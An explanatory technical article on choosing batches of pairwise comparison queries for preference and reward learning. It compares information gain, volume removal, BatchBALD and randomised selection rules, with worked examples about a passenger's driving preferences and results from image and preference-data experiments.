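# Choosing batches of pairwise comparisons for preference learning: information gain against redundancy

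## How preferences are learned from comparisons, and why questions are asked in batches

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make between options. A system shows someone two items, such as two routes for a self-driving car or two replies from a chatbot, asks which is better, and fits a scoring function to the answers. Each such question is called a comparison query, and it may be answered by a user, a paid annotator, or a second language model acting as judge.

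People find comparing easier than most other ways of stating a preference. *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), a blog post from Stanford's ILIAD robotics laboratory, gives the example of rating a robot's attempt to grasp an object from 0 to 10. Few viewers could do that reliably, but most could pick the better of two attempts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) makes a similar case for text, where choosing between two replies is often much easier than writing an ideal one. However, a pairwise comparison yields at most one bit of information, the same as a fair coin toss, as *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) notes. When labels are expensive or tedious to provide, it is therefore useful to choose the questions carefully, a practice known as active learning.

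### From answers to a score

A reward model is a function, fitted to comparison answers, that gives each item a score. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) uses the simplest kind, a linear model. It describes each trajectory (the sequence of a robot's states and actions) by a short list of numbers, its features φ. In the paper's driving simulator, the features are distance to the closest lane, speed, heading angle and distance to the other vehicle. The score is a weighted sum of the features, R = w·φ, and learning someone's preferences means learning the weights w.

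For language models, developers usually take a pretrained model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole network on comparisons. If they freeze everything below the new layer, the output is again linear in φ, which is now the network's internal summary of the prompt and reply. This φ is a longer list of features. Liu and colleagues give 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model.

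What a linear reward model can learn from a query depends only on the feature difference, ψ = φ(A) − φ(B). The Bradley–Terry model turns that difference into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·ψ))

Suppose routes differ in two features, speed and distance from the nearest car. Route A is one unit faster than route B and passes two units closer to the nearest car, so ψ = (1, −2). A cautious passenger has weights w = (0.6, 0.8). Then w·ψ = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so the passenger chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, and B otherwise.

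Adding the same amount to every score changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. Fitting w is a logistic regression on feature differences. A longer w describes a more consistent chooser. For example, doubling the cautious passenger's weights doesn't change the ranking of the routes, but it lowers the chance of choosing A from 0.27 to 0.12.

### The belief over w

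An active learner needs both an estimate of w and a measure of how uncertain each part of that estimate is. It therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible weights, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each answer. The new probability of any w is proportional to its old probability times the probability of that answer given w.

Suppose the only alternative to the cautious passenger is a hurried one with w = (1, 0), who cares only about speed and would choose A with probability 0.73. The two candidates start out equally likely, and the person picks B. A cautious passenger picks B 73% of the time and a hurried one 27%, so the belief moves from 50:50 to 73:27.

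Real problems have a continuum of candidates, and the exact distribution soon has no convenient formula. Biyik and colleagues represent it with 1,000 samples of w, which they draw using an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that spends more time where the belief is high. They then use averages over the samples to approximate averages over the belief.

The usual substitute with neural networks is to fit several reward models, called an ensemble, to the same answers and use their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that starting the networks from different random seeds made them differ enough to be useful. It also tests dropout, which takes less compute and runs one network many times with random parts of its last layer switched off. Ensembles can be small, and three independently trained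 reward models were enough in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022). For language models, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) puts an ensemble of small networks on top of one frozen model and uses the mean of their outputs as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty.

It is still unclear how far to trust such a spread. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, queried the pairs on which their ensemble's predictions varied most. They called this "a crude approximation" and found that it made performance worse on some tasks. Every score described below assumes that the belief is accurate, so if the belief is poor, even a well-designed score will lead to the wrong questions.

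### What one question is worth

The information gain of a query is the expected fall in uncertainty about w once the answer arrives. Entropy, written H and measured in bits, is the standard measure of uncertainty: it is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. There are two equivalent ways to write the gain, where E stands for an average:

information gain = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

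The first line is the definition. In the example, the two candidates start out equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Either answer shifts the belief to 73:27 in favor of one candidate, which leaves 0.84 bits, so the question provides 0.16 bits of information.

The second line gets the same figure from uncertainty about the answer. Its first term is the total predictive uncertainty, which is how uncertain the person's choice is when w is unknown. Averaged over the two candidates, the chance of A is one half, so this term is 1 bit. The second term is the expected answer noise, which is how uncertain the choice would remain if w were known. This is 0.84 bits for each candidate, so the difference is again 0.16 bits.

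*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) bases its method on the second form because it is easier to compute. The first form requires the entropy over a long vector of weights, which is hard to compute, and a new belief update for every possible answer to every candidate query. The second form uses only the current belief and measures entropy over the two possible answers to a comparison. A query scores well when candidate weight vectors give confident but conflicting predictions, so the method is called Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD.

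The subtraction matters because a 50/50 prediction can have two quite different causes. The system may lack the data to say which kind of person it is dealing with, or the two options may really be tied for everyone. Here are three queries put to the same pair of candidate passengers:

| Route A compared with route B | Chance of A, cautious | Chance of A, hurried | Average | Predictive uncertainty (bits) | Answer noise (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
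|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 unit faster, 2 units closer | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 3 units faster, 6 units closer | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The average prediction is the same in every row. In the first row, the answer is a coin toss whoever is answering, so it reveals nothing about which passenger is in the car. In the last row, the answer nearly settles which passenger it is. Statisticians call reducible uncertainty epistemic and irreducible uncertainty aleatoric.

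Predictive uncertainty alone does not distinguish these rows. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which rules based only on it repeatedly select points in noisy regions or close to the decision boundary. A lecture by Truong, in *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, gives a small example in which uncertainty sampling and BALD select different questions. Two samples from the belief give one question probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, and another question 0.4 and 0.5. Uncertainty sampling selects the second question because its predictive uncertainty is higher (0.99 bits against 0.88). BALD selects the first because its expected information gain is higher (about 0.035 bits against 0.007).

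### Volume removal, the older score

Before robotics researchers turned to information gain, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) described a method that chooses each query by the volume it is expected to remove from the space of hypotheses. The belief is like a heap of sand spread over the possible weights w. An answer removes little of the sand where w predicted the answer well and most of it where w did not. A query's score is the amount of sand the system expects to lose. In driving simulations, the method converged on the right reward faster than non-active alternatives did.

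If p is the average predicted chance that A wins a pairwise query, the expected volume removed is 1 − p² − (1 − p)². This score is largest at p = ½, where it equals ½. The formula has no term for answer noise, so all three rows of the table get the top score, including the row for a choice between two identical routes.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved more generally that a query whose options are all the same is a global optimum of volume removal. Under information gain, the same query is a global minimum. They conclude that volume removal had worked in practice only because its optimisers got stuck in local optima and didn't reach this useless global one. Even when the options differ, volume removal favours questions that people struggle to answer. If a robot's ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal splits the range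 in half, and the robot asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

Their experiments support this. With 100 simulated users on each of four tasks, information gain learned the reward from fewer queries than volume removal, even when users could also reply "About Equal". With that option, a question comparing two identical items is no longer optimal for volume removal. The team then asked 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a physical robot to each answer 15 questions from either method in shuffled order. Participants rated the information-gain questions easier on every task. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour produced by the reward learned from those questions.

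These samples are small, and the method predicts which questions are easy using the Bradley–Terry model, which may be wrong about a particular person. Still, a proof as well as the user study supports the case against volume removal. The group's first batch experiments, in 2018, used volume removal, but its later work on batches uses information gain.

### The batch loop

Everything so far concerns one question at a time. The batch version asks k questions between updates, and the procedure of Biyik and colleagues is typical:

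1. Build a pool of unlabelled comparison queries, in their case by sampling random pairs of trajectories.
2. Draw samples of w from the current belief and compute the information gain of every query in the pool. They keep only the 200 highest scorers.
3. Choose k queries from those that remain. Their default is 10.
4. Collect the answers to all k.
5. Update the belief with the answers and return to step 2.

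One reason to build a pool first is to avoid near-identical queries. An optimiser that searches the continuous space of trajectories can return almost the same query repeatedly, because a small change to a trajectory barely changes its score.

The language-model loop of Melikidze and colleagues has the same outline. For each prompt in the batch, 30 open-weight models each write a reply, which makes 435 possible pairs. The ensemble predicts a reward and an uncertainty for each reply, a selection rule picks one pair per prompt, and a large language model judges it. The team then trains the reward model on all the data collected so far before moving on to the next batch. Several of the selection rules they tested select pairs with a large predicted gap in quality instead of maximizing information gain, because their aim is a dataset that trains a good chatbot, and an accurate reward model is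 only one way to achieve that.

Updating after every answer makes the person wait between questions. In the robotics setting, each update requires sampling from the belief again and solving a new optimisation problem, and with a Gaussian process or a neural network it requires refitting the model. Biyik and colleagues recall that participants in an earlier user study of one-at-a-time querying complained about its speed. Updating this often also prevents annotators from working in parallel, because each question depends on the previous answer. Batching requires only one update per batch of k answers and lets several people who share roughly the same preferences label at once, but the system usually needs more answers in total to learn the reward equally well.

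Batches need extra answers because the system chooses the questions without seeing any of the answers. In one-at-a-time querying, the system can use each answer to choose the next question. Once the passenger in the example has picked B, the belief stands at 73:27 in favour of caution, and a sensible next question would probe what kind of caution. A batch of ten has 1,024 possible sets of answers, and the system must commit to all ten questions before it sees the first answer. Step 2 therefore scores every query using the belief held before the batch. If one query scores highly, a near-copy of it scores just as highly, although answering either would make the other much less useful. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in their paper on *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning, warn that taking the top few queries by score produces a batch of nearly identical ones.

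## How much a batch loses when its questions overlap

The value of a batch is the expected fall in uncertainty about w once all k answers arrive. If y₁ to yₖ stand for the answers, the two ways of writing it look just as they did for one query:

joint information gain = H(w) − E[H(w | y₁, …, yₖ)]

joint information gain = H(y₁, …, yₖ) − E[H(y₁, …, yₖ | w)]

*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) introduced joint information gain as a score for batches of unlabelled images, and Biyik and colleagues set out the same objective for comparison queries. Top-k selection instead maximises the sum of the k individual gains, which counts shared information twice when two questions overlap.

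### Measuring the overlap

Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with weights w answers each query by a separate, suitably biased coin toss. Given w, the answers are therefore independent and their entropies add up:

E[H(y₁, …, yₖ | w)] = E[H(y₁ | w)] + … + E[H(yₖ | w)]

The sum of the single-query gains contains exactly the same answer-noise terms. Subtracting the joint gain from that sum cancels them and leaves

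redundancy = H(y₁) + … + H(yₖ) − H(y₁, …, yₖ)

The right-hand side is the total correlation of the answers, a standard measure of how much several uncertain quantities depend on one another. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) gives the full derivation. Total correlation is zero when the answers are independent under the current belief and positive otherwise, so the sum of the single gains is never less than the joint gain. The formula uses only predicted answers, so a system can calculate the redundancy before anyone answers a question.

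Suppose a batch contains the query "1 unit faster, 2 units closer" twice, with trivial changes to the routes. Each answer alone has 1 bit of entropy, but the cautious and hurried passengers would each give the same answer both times with probability 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61, so the first answer partly predicts the second. The joint entropy is therefore 1.967 bits instead of 2. The difference of 0.033 bits is the redundancy, and it reduces the batch's information gain to 0.287 bits, from the 0.320 bits obtained by adding the two queries' separate gains.

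Redundancy is a property of the whole batch, and checking questions two at a time can overestimate or underestimate it. For example, if the six possible rankings of three items are equally likely and a person always answers according to their ranking, each of the three possible comparisons gives 1 bit on its own. All three together give log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits, because a person who puts X above Y and Y above Z must also put X above Z. The redundancy is therefore 3 − 2.585 = 0.415 bits, but any two of the comparisons share only 0.082 bits, for a total of 0.245 bits across the three pairs.

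Subtracting the information shared by each pair of questions can underestimate what a batch gains. A batch of three copies of a 1-bit question gains 1 bit. The individual gains sum to 3 bits, but each of the three pairs shares 1 bit, so the corrected estimate is 0. *Speeding Up BatchBALD* (Kirsch, 2023) reports this problem with a pairwise correction that worked on small batches of images. On larger batches, it subtracted so much that scores became negative, and the method began to pick uninformative images.

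### Four questions with reliable answers

Overlap does most damage when answers contain no noise. Each query then gains the full entropy of its answer. Suppose the current belief leaves these four questions about a passenger:

| Question | What the answer reveals | Current odds | Gain alone (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whether the passenger would give up comfort for speed | 50:50 | 1 |
| A′ | The same thing, using slightly different routes | 50:50 | 1 |
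| B | Whether the passenger prefers motorways to city streets, which is unrelated to A | 75:25 | 0.811 |
| C | Whether the passenger prefers arriving to crashing | Already known | 0 |

For a batch of two questions, top-k selection picks A and A′. Their scores add up to 2 bits, but the second answer only repeats the first, so the batch gains 1 bit. A and B together gain 1.811 bits, 81% more from the same number of labels.

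Choosing questions only for variety doesn't solve the problem. C is unlike all the other questions, so a rule based only on dissimilarity would favor including it. But A and C together yield 1 bit, no more than A and A′.

The waste grows with batch size. If a batch held ten copies of A, nine would contribute nothing. Kirsch and colleagues tested a milder case by adding two slightly altered copies of every image to a set of handwritten digits. On this set, top-k selection in batches of ten did worse than choosing images at random.

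### Repeated questions with noisy answers

People make mistakes, so asking the same question again can help to correct the first answer. Suppose each answer to A is wrong 20% of the time. The first answer then provides 0.278 bits of information, which is 1 bit of predictive uncertainty minus 0.722 bits of answer noise. If A is asked twice and the errors are independent, the two answers agree 68% of the time and have a joint entropy of 1.904 bits. Subtracting the noise in both answers leaves 0.461 bits. The second answer therefore adds about 0.18 bits, 66% as much as the first.

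| Chance that each answer is wrong | One asking (bits) | Two askings (bits) | Share of its value the repeat keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.742 | 40% |
| 20% | 0.278 | 0.461 | 66% |
| 30% | 0.119 | 0.219 | 84% |
| 40% | 0.029 | 0.057 | 96% |

A batch loses less to overlap when answers are noisy. As the error rate rises from 20% to 40%, the value of asking a question once falls about tenfold, but the redundancy between two askings falls roughly eightyfold, from 0.096 bits to 0.001. Kirsch conjectures that overlap also matters less late in training, because the model's predictions become independent of one another as data accumulate and its parameters converge. The sum of the single gains should then be closer to the joint gain. Early on, when the belief is still broad, the sum is a poor approximation.

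Noise can even make repeating A the better choice. At 20% error, B gains 0.212 bits, so A with B gains 0.490 bits, while asking A twice gains 0.461. The advantage of asking B over repeating A has shrunk from 81% to 6%. At 30% error, A with B gains only 0.208 bits, while A twice gains 0.219. The two batches tie at exactly 25% error, because one answer then moves the belief about A from 50:50 to 75:25, which is where the belief about B started. Above that rate, one answer leaves the belief about A less certain than the initial belief about B, so repeating A gains more.

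A batch made entirely of copies still loses most of its summed gain. Asking A ten times at 20% error gives single gains that sum to 2.78 bits, but the joint gain is only 0.935 bits. It can't exceed 1 bit because A concerns one fact with even odds. The first two answers supply 0.461 bits, and the other eight together add 0.474.

An error rate of 20% is realistic, though rates vary widely. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) reports that noise exceeds 20% in many preference datasets. Estimates in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) range from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF to 48% for SHP, both widely used datasets. In practice, the benefit of asking again seems to match the arithmetic. In the *ActiveLab* (2023) experiments, which sent some labelled examples to additional annotators, re-labelling helped more when annotators were noisier and appeared vital above 20% noise.

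*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart, and preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Independent errors at a rate of 20% would produce the same agreement, but with so few comparisons, the true error rate could easily be 12% or 30%. Participants repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one reply much better and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better, so repeating a comparison is probably worth more when the choice is close.

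Some annotators may answer inconsistently because they have no settled preference, rather than by mistake. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the median annotator in the PRISM dataset gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. If an annotator has no settled preference, there is no fixed w for a second question to help estimate.

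### When the errors are not independent

The table assumes that errors in the two answers are independent. Errors from inattention may well be, but a bias produces the same wrong answer every time. If a judge always prefers the longer reply, asking it the same question twice gives no more information than asking once.

Language-model judges often behave this way. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) re-ran two of them on 29 questions and found that about 14% of verdicts changed. On many questions the verdict almost never changed, while on others it was close to a coin toss. Asking again can add information on the unstable questions but adds very little on the stable ones, whether or not the verdict is right.

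Using different judges helps less than one might expect because their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten open-weight judges on preference pairs, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. On another labelling task, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

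Such correlations considerably reduce the value of a repeat. If the error rate for question A stays at 20% but the errors in its two answers have a correlation of 0.56, the second answer adds 0.055 bits, compared with 0.182 if the errors were independent. That is only a fifth of what the first answer adds. A system that assumes independent errors will therefore request too many repeats.

### Diminishing returns and the number of possible batches

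When answers are independent given w, joint gain is monotone: adding a query never lowers it, because on average another answer can't make w more uncertain. It is also submodular, which means that a query adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. The reason lies in the formula for what a new query, with answer y, adds to a set S already in the batch:

added gain = H(y | answers to S) − E[H(y | w)]

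The second term is the answer noise of the new query, and under independence it doesn't depend on S. The first term never rises as S grows, because extra answers cannot, on average, make y harder to predict. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) proves both properties for any observations that are independent given the unknowns.

Without independence, questions can provide more information together than separately. Krause and Guestrin give an example with coin tosses, and the same can happen in labelling. Suppose a software fault has a 50% chance of reversing every answer an annotator gives. Neither the answer to A nor the answer to C alone reveals anything about the passenger. If both questions are asked, the answer to C shows whether the fault occurred, so the answer to A provides its full bit of information. One fix is to treat the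 fault as another unknown alongside w, which makes the answers independent again. *Batch greedy maximization of non-submodular functions* (2020) instead develops guarantees for selection when submodularity fails.

Even when both properties hold, checking every batch is impractical. There are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 queries from Biyik and colleagues' shortlist of 200. At a million batches per second, checking them all would take roughly 700 years, and scoring each batch exactly means summing over all 1,024 possible sets of answers.

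Greedy selection, which adds one query at a time, guarantees at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible gain. Krause and Guestrin prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless P = NP.

### Why joint gain needs no separate diversity term

Maximising joint gain produces a varied batch whenever variety adds information, even though the formula doesn't measure how different two questions look. In the examples above, it favours B over A′ when answers are reliable, but favours asking A again over asking B when 30% of answers are wrong. C adds nothing to the joint gain at any error rate.

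A bonus for dissimilarity can't handle both the reliable and the noisy case without retuning. Someone has to decide how many bits a unit of distance is worth, and a bonus large enough to keep A′ out of the batch in the reliable case could also keep out the useful repeat in the noisy one. Kirsch and Gal (2021), in *PowerEvaluationBALD*, observe that joint scoring already ranks a diverse batch above a batch of similar points, and they propose randomness as a way to get diversity with less computation. Like randomness, clustering and distance measures are substitutes for calculating the total correlation.

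Besides speed, another reason to use substitutes is that representing the belief with samples limits how much information a batch can appear to gain. With M equally weighted samples, the limit is log₂ M bits. For an ensemble of three reward models, that is 1.58 bits. Two noise-free questions can reach this limit, and every remaining query then appears to add nothing. With a thousand samples, the limit is about 10 bits.

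Joint gain also counts every bit of information about w equally. Kirsch and Gal point out that BALD does not account for the distribution of the test data, so a batch may gain information about weights that rarely matter in use. Spreading questions over the prompts that users send can correct for this, but it changes the learning objective and would be worth doing even if the batch had no redundancy.

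## Selecting on joint information, and the cheaper randomised versions

Joint information gain penalises a batch for exactly the overlap between its queries, provided the system can compute it. BatchBALD, which Kirsch and colleagues built on this score, uses greedy selection and a table of predicted answers. They designed it for images with many possible labels. The calculation is much easier for comparison queries, which have only two answers.

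### Building a batch one query at a time

The method needs a set of weight vectors w sampled from the current belief. For every query in the pool, each sample predicts the probability of each answer. The procedure is then:

1. Start with an empty batch.
2. Take a candidate query and list every possible pattern of answers to the batch plus that candidate. For each sample of w, multiply the probabilities of the individual answers to get the probability of the pattern. Then average over the samples.
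3. Compute the entropy of this joint distribution and subtract the answer noise of every query in it. This gives the joint gain of the enlarged batch.
4. Do the same for every other candidate, and add the one that gives the largest joint gain.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the batch holds k queries.

The multiplication in step 2 has to come before the averaging, because averaging first would treat the answers as independent and lead back to top-k selection.

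Suppose the belief assigns equal probability to four types of passenger, who are either cautious or hurried and prefer either motorways or city streets. The table gives the chance that each type would choose the first route in each of three queries.

| Query | Cautious, motorway | Cautious, city | Hurried, motorway | Hurried, city | Gain alone (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort: gentle route or fast route | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.531 |
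| Near-copy: the same choice, slightly less clear-cut | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.390 |
| Road type: motorway or city streets | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.278 |

For a batch of two, top-k selection takes the comfort query and its near-copy, which together gain 0.681 bits. Greedy selection also starts with the comfort query. The near-copy would then add only 0.150 bits, because its answer will match the first one 78% of the time. The road-type query still adds its full 0.278 bits, so greedy selection picks it. The resulting batch gains 0.809 bits, 19% more than the top-k batch.

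Choosing 10 queries from a shortlist of 200 this way takes only 1,955 joint-gain calculations.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible joint gain assumes that answers are independent, that the system calculates each gain exactly, and that every query takes up one place in the batch.

The last condition fails when some questions take more effort than others, as when one pair of chatbot replies takes far longer to read than another. *ConBatch-BAL* (Morato, Andriotis and Khademi, 2025) studies a case like this, in which an annotator travels between buildings in Rotterdam and the effort each label takes depends on the previous stop. It warns that submodularity may not hold in such cases. One of its rules takes the highest-scoring building that the remaining budget allows, and the other limits each pick to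 an equal share of what is left. When effort was measured by travel distance, both rules reached their accuracy targets in fewer rounds than random selection, although neither has a guarantee.

Even where every assumption holds, the 63% refers to information gain under the system's current belief, which may be wrong.

### Reducing the cost

A batch of k comparison queries has 2ᵏ possible patterns of answers, which is 1,024 for ten queries, about a million for twenty and about a billion for thirty. The number grows much faster for images with ten possible labels each, where a batch of ten already has ten billion patterns.

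Kirsch and colleagues save some of this work by storing the pattern probabilities for the queries already in the batch and reusing them for every candidate. After roughly the fourth image, they also stop listing every pattern and instead estimate the joint entropy from 10,000 patterns drawn at random from the predicted distribution. With two answers per query, a list of 10,000 patterns can hold every pattern for up to 13 queries, so a typical robotics batch of ten needs no sampling.

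Larger batches do need it, and the estimates get worse as the batch grows. On images, they degrade so quickly that BatchBALD essentially picks the later members of a batch at random, according to Kirsch and Gal.

The other shortcut is the pairwise correction, which subtracts the information shared by each pair of answers from the sum of the single-query gains. Each pair of comparison queries has only four patterns of answers, and a shortlist of 200 contains 19,900 pairs, so a system could compute all the pairwise terms once and look them up. In Kirsch's test on handwritten digits, the pairwise version chose a batch of ten in 2 minutes, while BatchBALD took 30 minutes, and the resulting classifiers were about equally accurate. Rubashevskii and colleagues independently developed the same idea. On a pool of about 50,000 digits, their version took 18 seconds to choose ten images and 20 seconds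 to choose twenty, while BatchBALD took 269 and 839 seconds. The computation it needs grows with the square of the pool size, so it suits a shortlist better than a very large pool.

Kirsch suggests, but did not test, a stopping rule to catch the over-subtraction that spoiled larger batches. The rule is to calculate a second estimate that includes overlap among triples, and to stop adding to the batch when the two estimates diverge.

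### BatchBALD on duplicated images

The BatchBALD experiments use image classification, so they show how the method handles redundancy but not how well it learns preferences. In the most direct test of redundancy, Kirsch and colleagues duplicated images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and varied the number of copies. They started each run with 20 labelled images, acquired ten more at a time, and retrained the network from scratch after every batch. The table shows how many labels each method needed to reach 90% accuracy.

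| Extra copies of each image | Top-k selection | BatchBALD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 |
| 1 | 160 | 100 |
| 2 | 280 | 100 |
| 4 | 300 | 100 |

Duplicates did not affect BatchBALD, because a second copy adds almost no information once the first is in the batch. Top-k selection needed two and a half times as many labels with four extra copies as with none.

Savings were smaller on ordinary data. In the main MNIST experiment, BatchBALD reached 95% accuracy with a median of 200 labels, against 250 for top-k selection. On CINIC-10, which has ten classes of photographs, it reached 59% accuracy with 1,170 labels instead of 1,330, a saving of 12%. On EMNIST, which has 47 classes of letters and digits, top-k selection did no better than random selection, while BatchBALD beat both.

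Preference data probably falls somewhere between these cases. A pool of random trajectory pairs can contain many questions about the same trade-off, much like the duplicated digits. But people are far less consistent when they state preferences than when they label digits, and overlap between questions is less wasteful when answers are noisy.

### Drawing the batch at random

Randomised rules keep the cheap single-query scores and change only how the system uses them. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, draw the batch at random without replacement, giving higher-scoring queries a better chance. If s is a query's information gain and r is its rank in the pool, with 1 for the highest, their three rules are:

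- PowerBALD: probability proportional to s^β
- SoftmaxBALD: probability proportional to e^(βs)
- SoftRankBALD: probability proportional to r^(−β)

The number β controls how much the score matters. At β = 0 all three rules choose uniformly at random, and as β grows they approach top-k selection. The change takes one line of code, which adds independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, to log s, s or −log r before taking the k highest results.

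With β = 1, the rules treat the three passenger queries, plus one useless query, quite differently. These are the chances of being drawn first:

| Query | Gain alone (bits) | PowerBALD | SoftmaxBALD | SoftRankBALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0.531 | 44% | 31% | 48% |
| Near-copy | 0.390 | 33% | 27% | 24% |
| Road type | 0.278 | 23% | 24% | 16% |
| Useless | 0 | 0% | 18% | 12% |

SoftmaxBALD only weakly favours good comparison queries over bad ones at this setting. A comparison yields at most 1 bit of information, so even a perfect query is only e (about 2.7) times as likely to be selected as a useless one. In a large pool of mostly uninformative pairs, the batch would be close to a uniform random sample. PowerBALD avoids this because it never selects a query with no expected information gain. SoftRankBALD makes sense when the order of the scores is more reliable than their size.

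The rules break up clusters without measuring similarity. For example, a shortlist of 200 might contain ten near-copies that score 0.5 bits each and 190 other queries that score 0.3. Top-k selection fills a batch of ten with the near-copies. Under PowerBALD with β = 1, the near-copies have only 8% of the total probability, so the batch will contain about one of them on average. At β = 8, their share of the first draw rises to 76%, and much of the clustering returns.

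This works only because the cluster is small. If 100 of the 200 queries were near-copies, PowerBALD would draw a near-copy 62% of the time, even with β = 1. Joint selection would usually stop picking them after the first few, however many were in the pool.

Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues justify the randomness by showing that scores change as labels arrive. They trained a digit classifier on 20 images, then added new labels one at a time and tracked the ranking of the remaining images. After about 50 labels, the original and new orders of the images that had ranked in the top 1% were negatively correlated. The images in this group that had first ranked highest now tended to rank below the others, because the model had since learned from similar images. Top-k selection relies on the ranking staying fixed for the whole batch, whereas the randomised rules allow for it to change.

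On digits repeated four times, all three rules clearly beat top-k selection and came close to BatchBALD at β = 1. With β tuned to 8, PowerBALD and SoftmaxBALD did better than BatchBALD, even though they chose ten images at a time to BatchBALD's five. Every image in this dataset has the same number of copies, so no single cluster dominates the pool, which favours a random draw.

The test on MIO-TCD, a collection of traffic-camera images, was more realistic because the data has natural duplicates and very uneven class sizes. In batches of 100, PowerBALD did slightly better than top-k selection and much better than uniform random selection. It also matched BADGE, a clustering-based method that needs more computation. PowerBALD also beat both top-k and random selection in a medical task, estimating how much a treatment helps different infants.

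To choose 500 images from a pool of 10,000, the randomised rules took 0.2 seconds, BADGE nearly 7 minutes and BatchBALD more than 8 hours. The journal version, *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), asks when slow batch methods are "pulling their weight". The gap in computing time is narrower for comparisons, because small batches of yes/no answers are quick to score jointly. The discussion of prompt coverage below includes a test on preference data that compares randomised rules with BAL-PM, a method that also spreads its questions over prompts.

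### When the samples misrepresent the uncertainty

Joint selection works only if the samples of w vary in the same ways that w is uncertain. Small ensembles can fail to do this in two ways, and the passenger example shows both.

Suppose an ensemble has two members, both cautious, but one prefers motorways and the other prefers city streets. They agree about the comfort query and its near-copy, so each query appears to gain 0 bits, and the redundancy between the queries also appears to be 0. Under the full belief, the pair of queries would gain 0.681 bits and have a redundancy of 0.240 bits. Because both members are cautious, the system never checks whether the passenger is.

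If the two members are a cautious passenger who likes motorways and a hurried one who likes city streets, every query keeps the average prediction and the single-query gain it had with four samples. But caution and a taste for motorways always go together in this ensemble, so the road-type query seems to repeat the comfort query, and its apparent contribution falls from 0.278 to 0.105 bits. The near-copy still appears to add 0.150 bits, so greedy selection picks it and ends up with the same batch as top-k selection. Checking the ensemble's predictions one query at a time would not reveal the problem.

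More samples make such accidental correlations less likely. Kirsch and Gal report that BatchBALD needs many dropout samples, while top-k selection does better with few, because noise in the scores adds some variety to the batch. BatchBALD also has to use the same sampled networks for every query, which with dropout means keeping the same parts of each network switched off. If the system drew a new dropout pattern for each query, the predictions would vary separately and the calculation would miss the overlap between queries.

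Randomised rules don't use joint predictions, so false correlations don't affect their choices. False agreement among ensemble members still does, and it affects PowerBALD most because PowerBALD never selects a comparison that the ensemble wrongly scores at zero.

### Tracking uncertainty in a neural reward model

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) introduces PreferenceEKF, a method that is meant to give better samples without training many networks. It tracks uncertainty along only 200 directions in the space of weights. Tracking uncertainty in full would need a covariance matrix, which records how every pair of weights varies together and whose size grows with the square of the number of weights.

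To find the directions, they train one network on eight labelled comparisons, save its weights at 200 points during training, and extract the main directions in which the weights moved. The belief is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over positions along those directions. After each answer, the belief is updated by an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm often used to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Here the measurement is the person's answer, and the filter replaces the Bradley–Terry curve with a straight line near the current estimate, so the update has a simple formula. The system can then draw any number of reward models from the belief (100 in the main experiments) and use them to calculate information gain.

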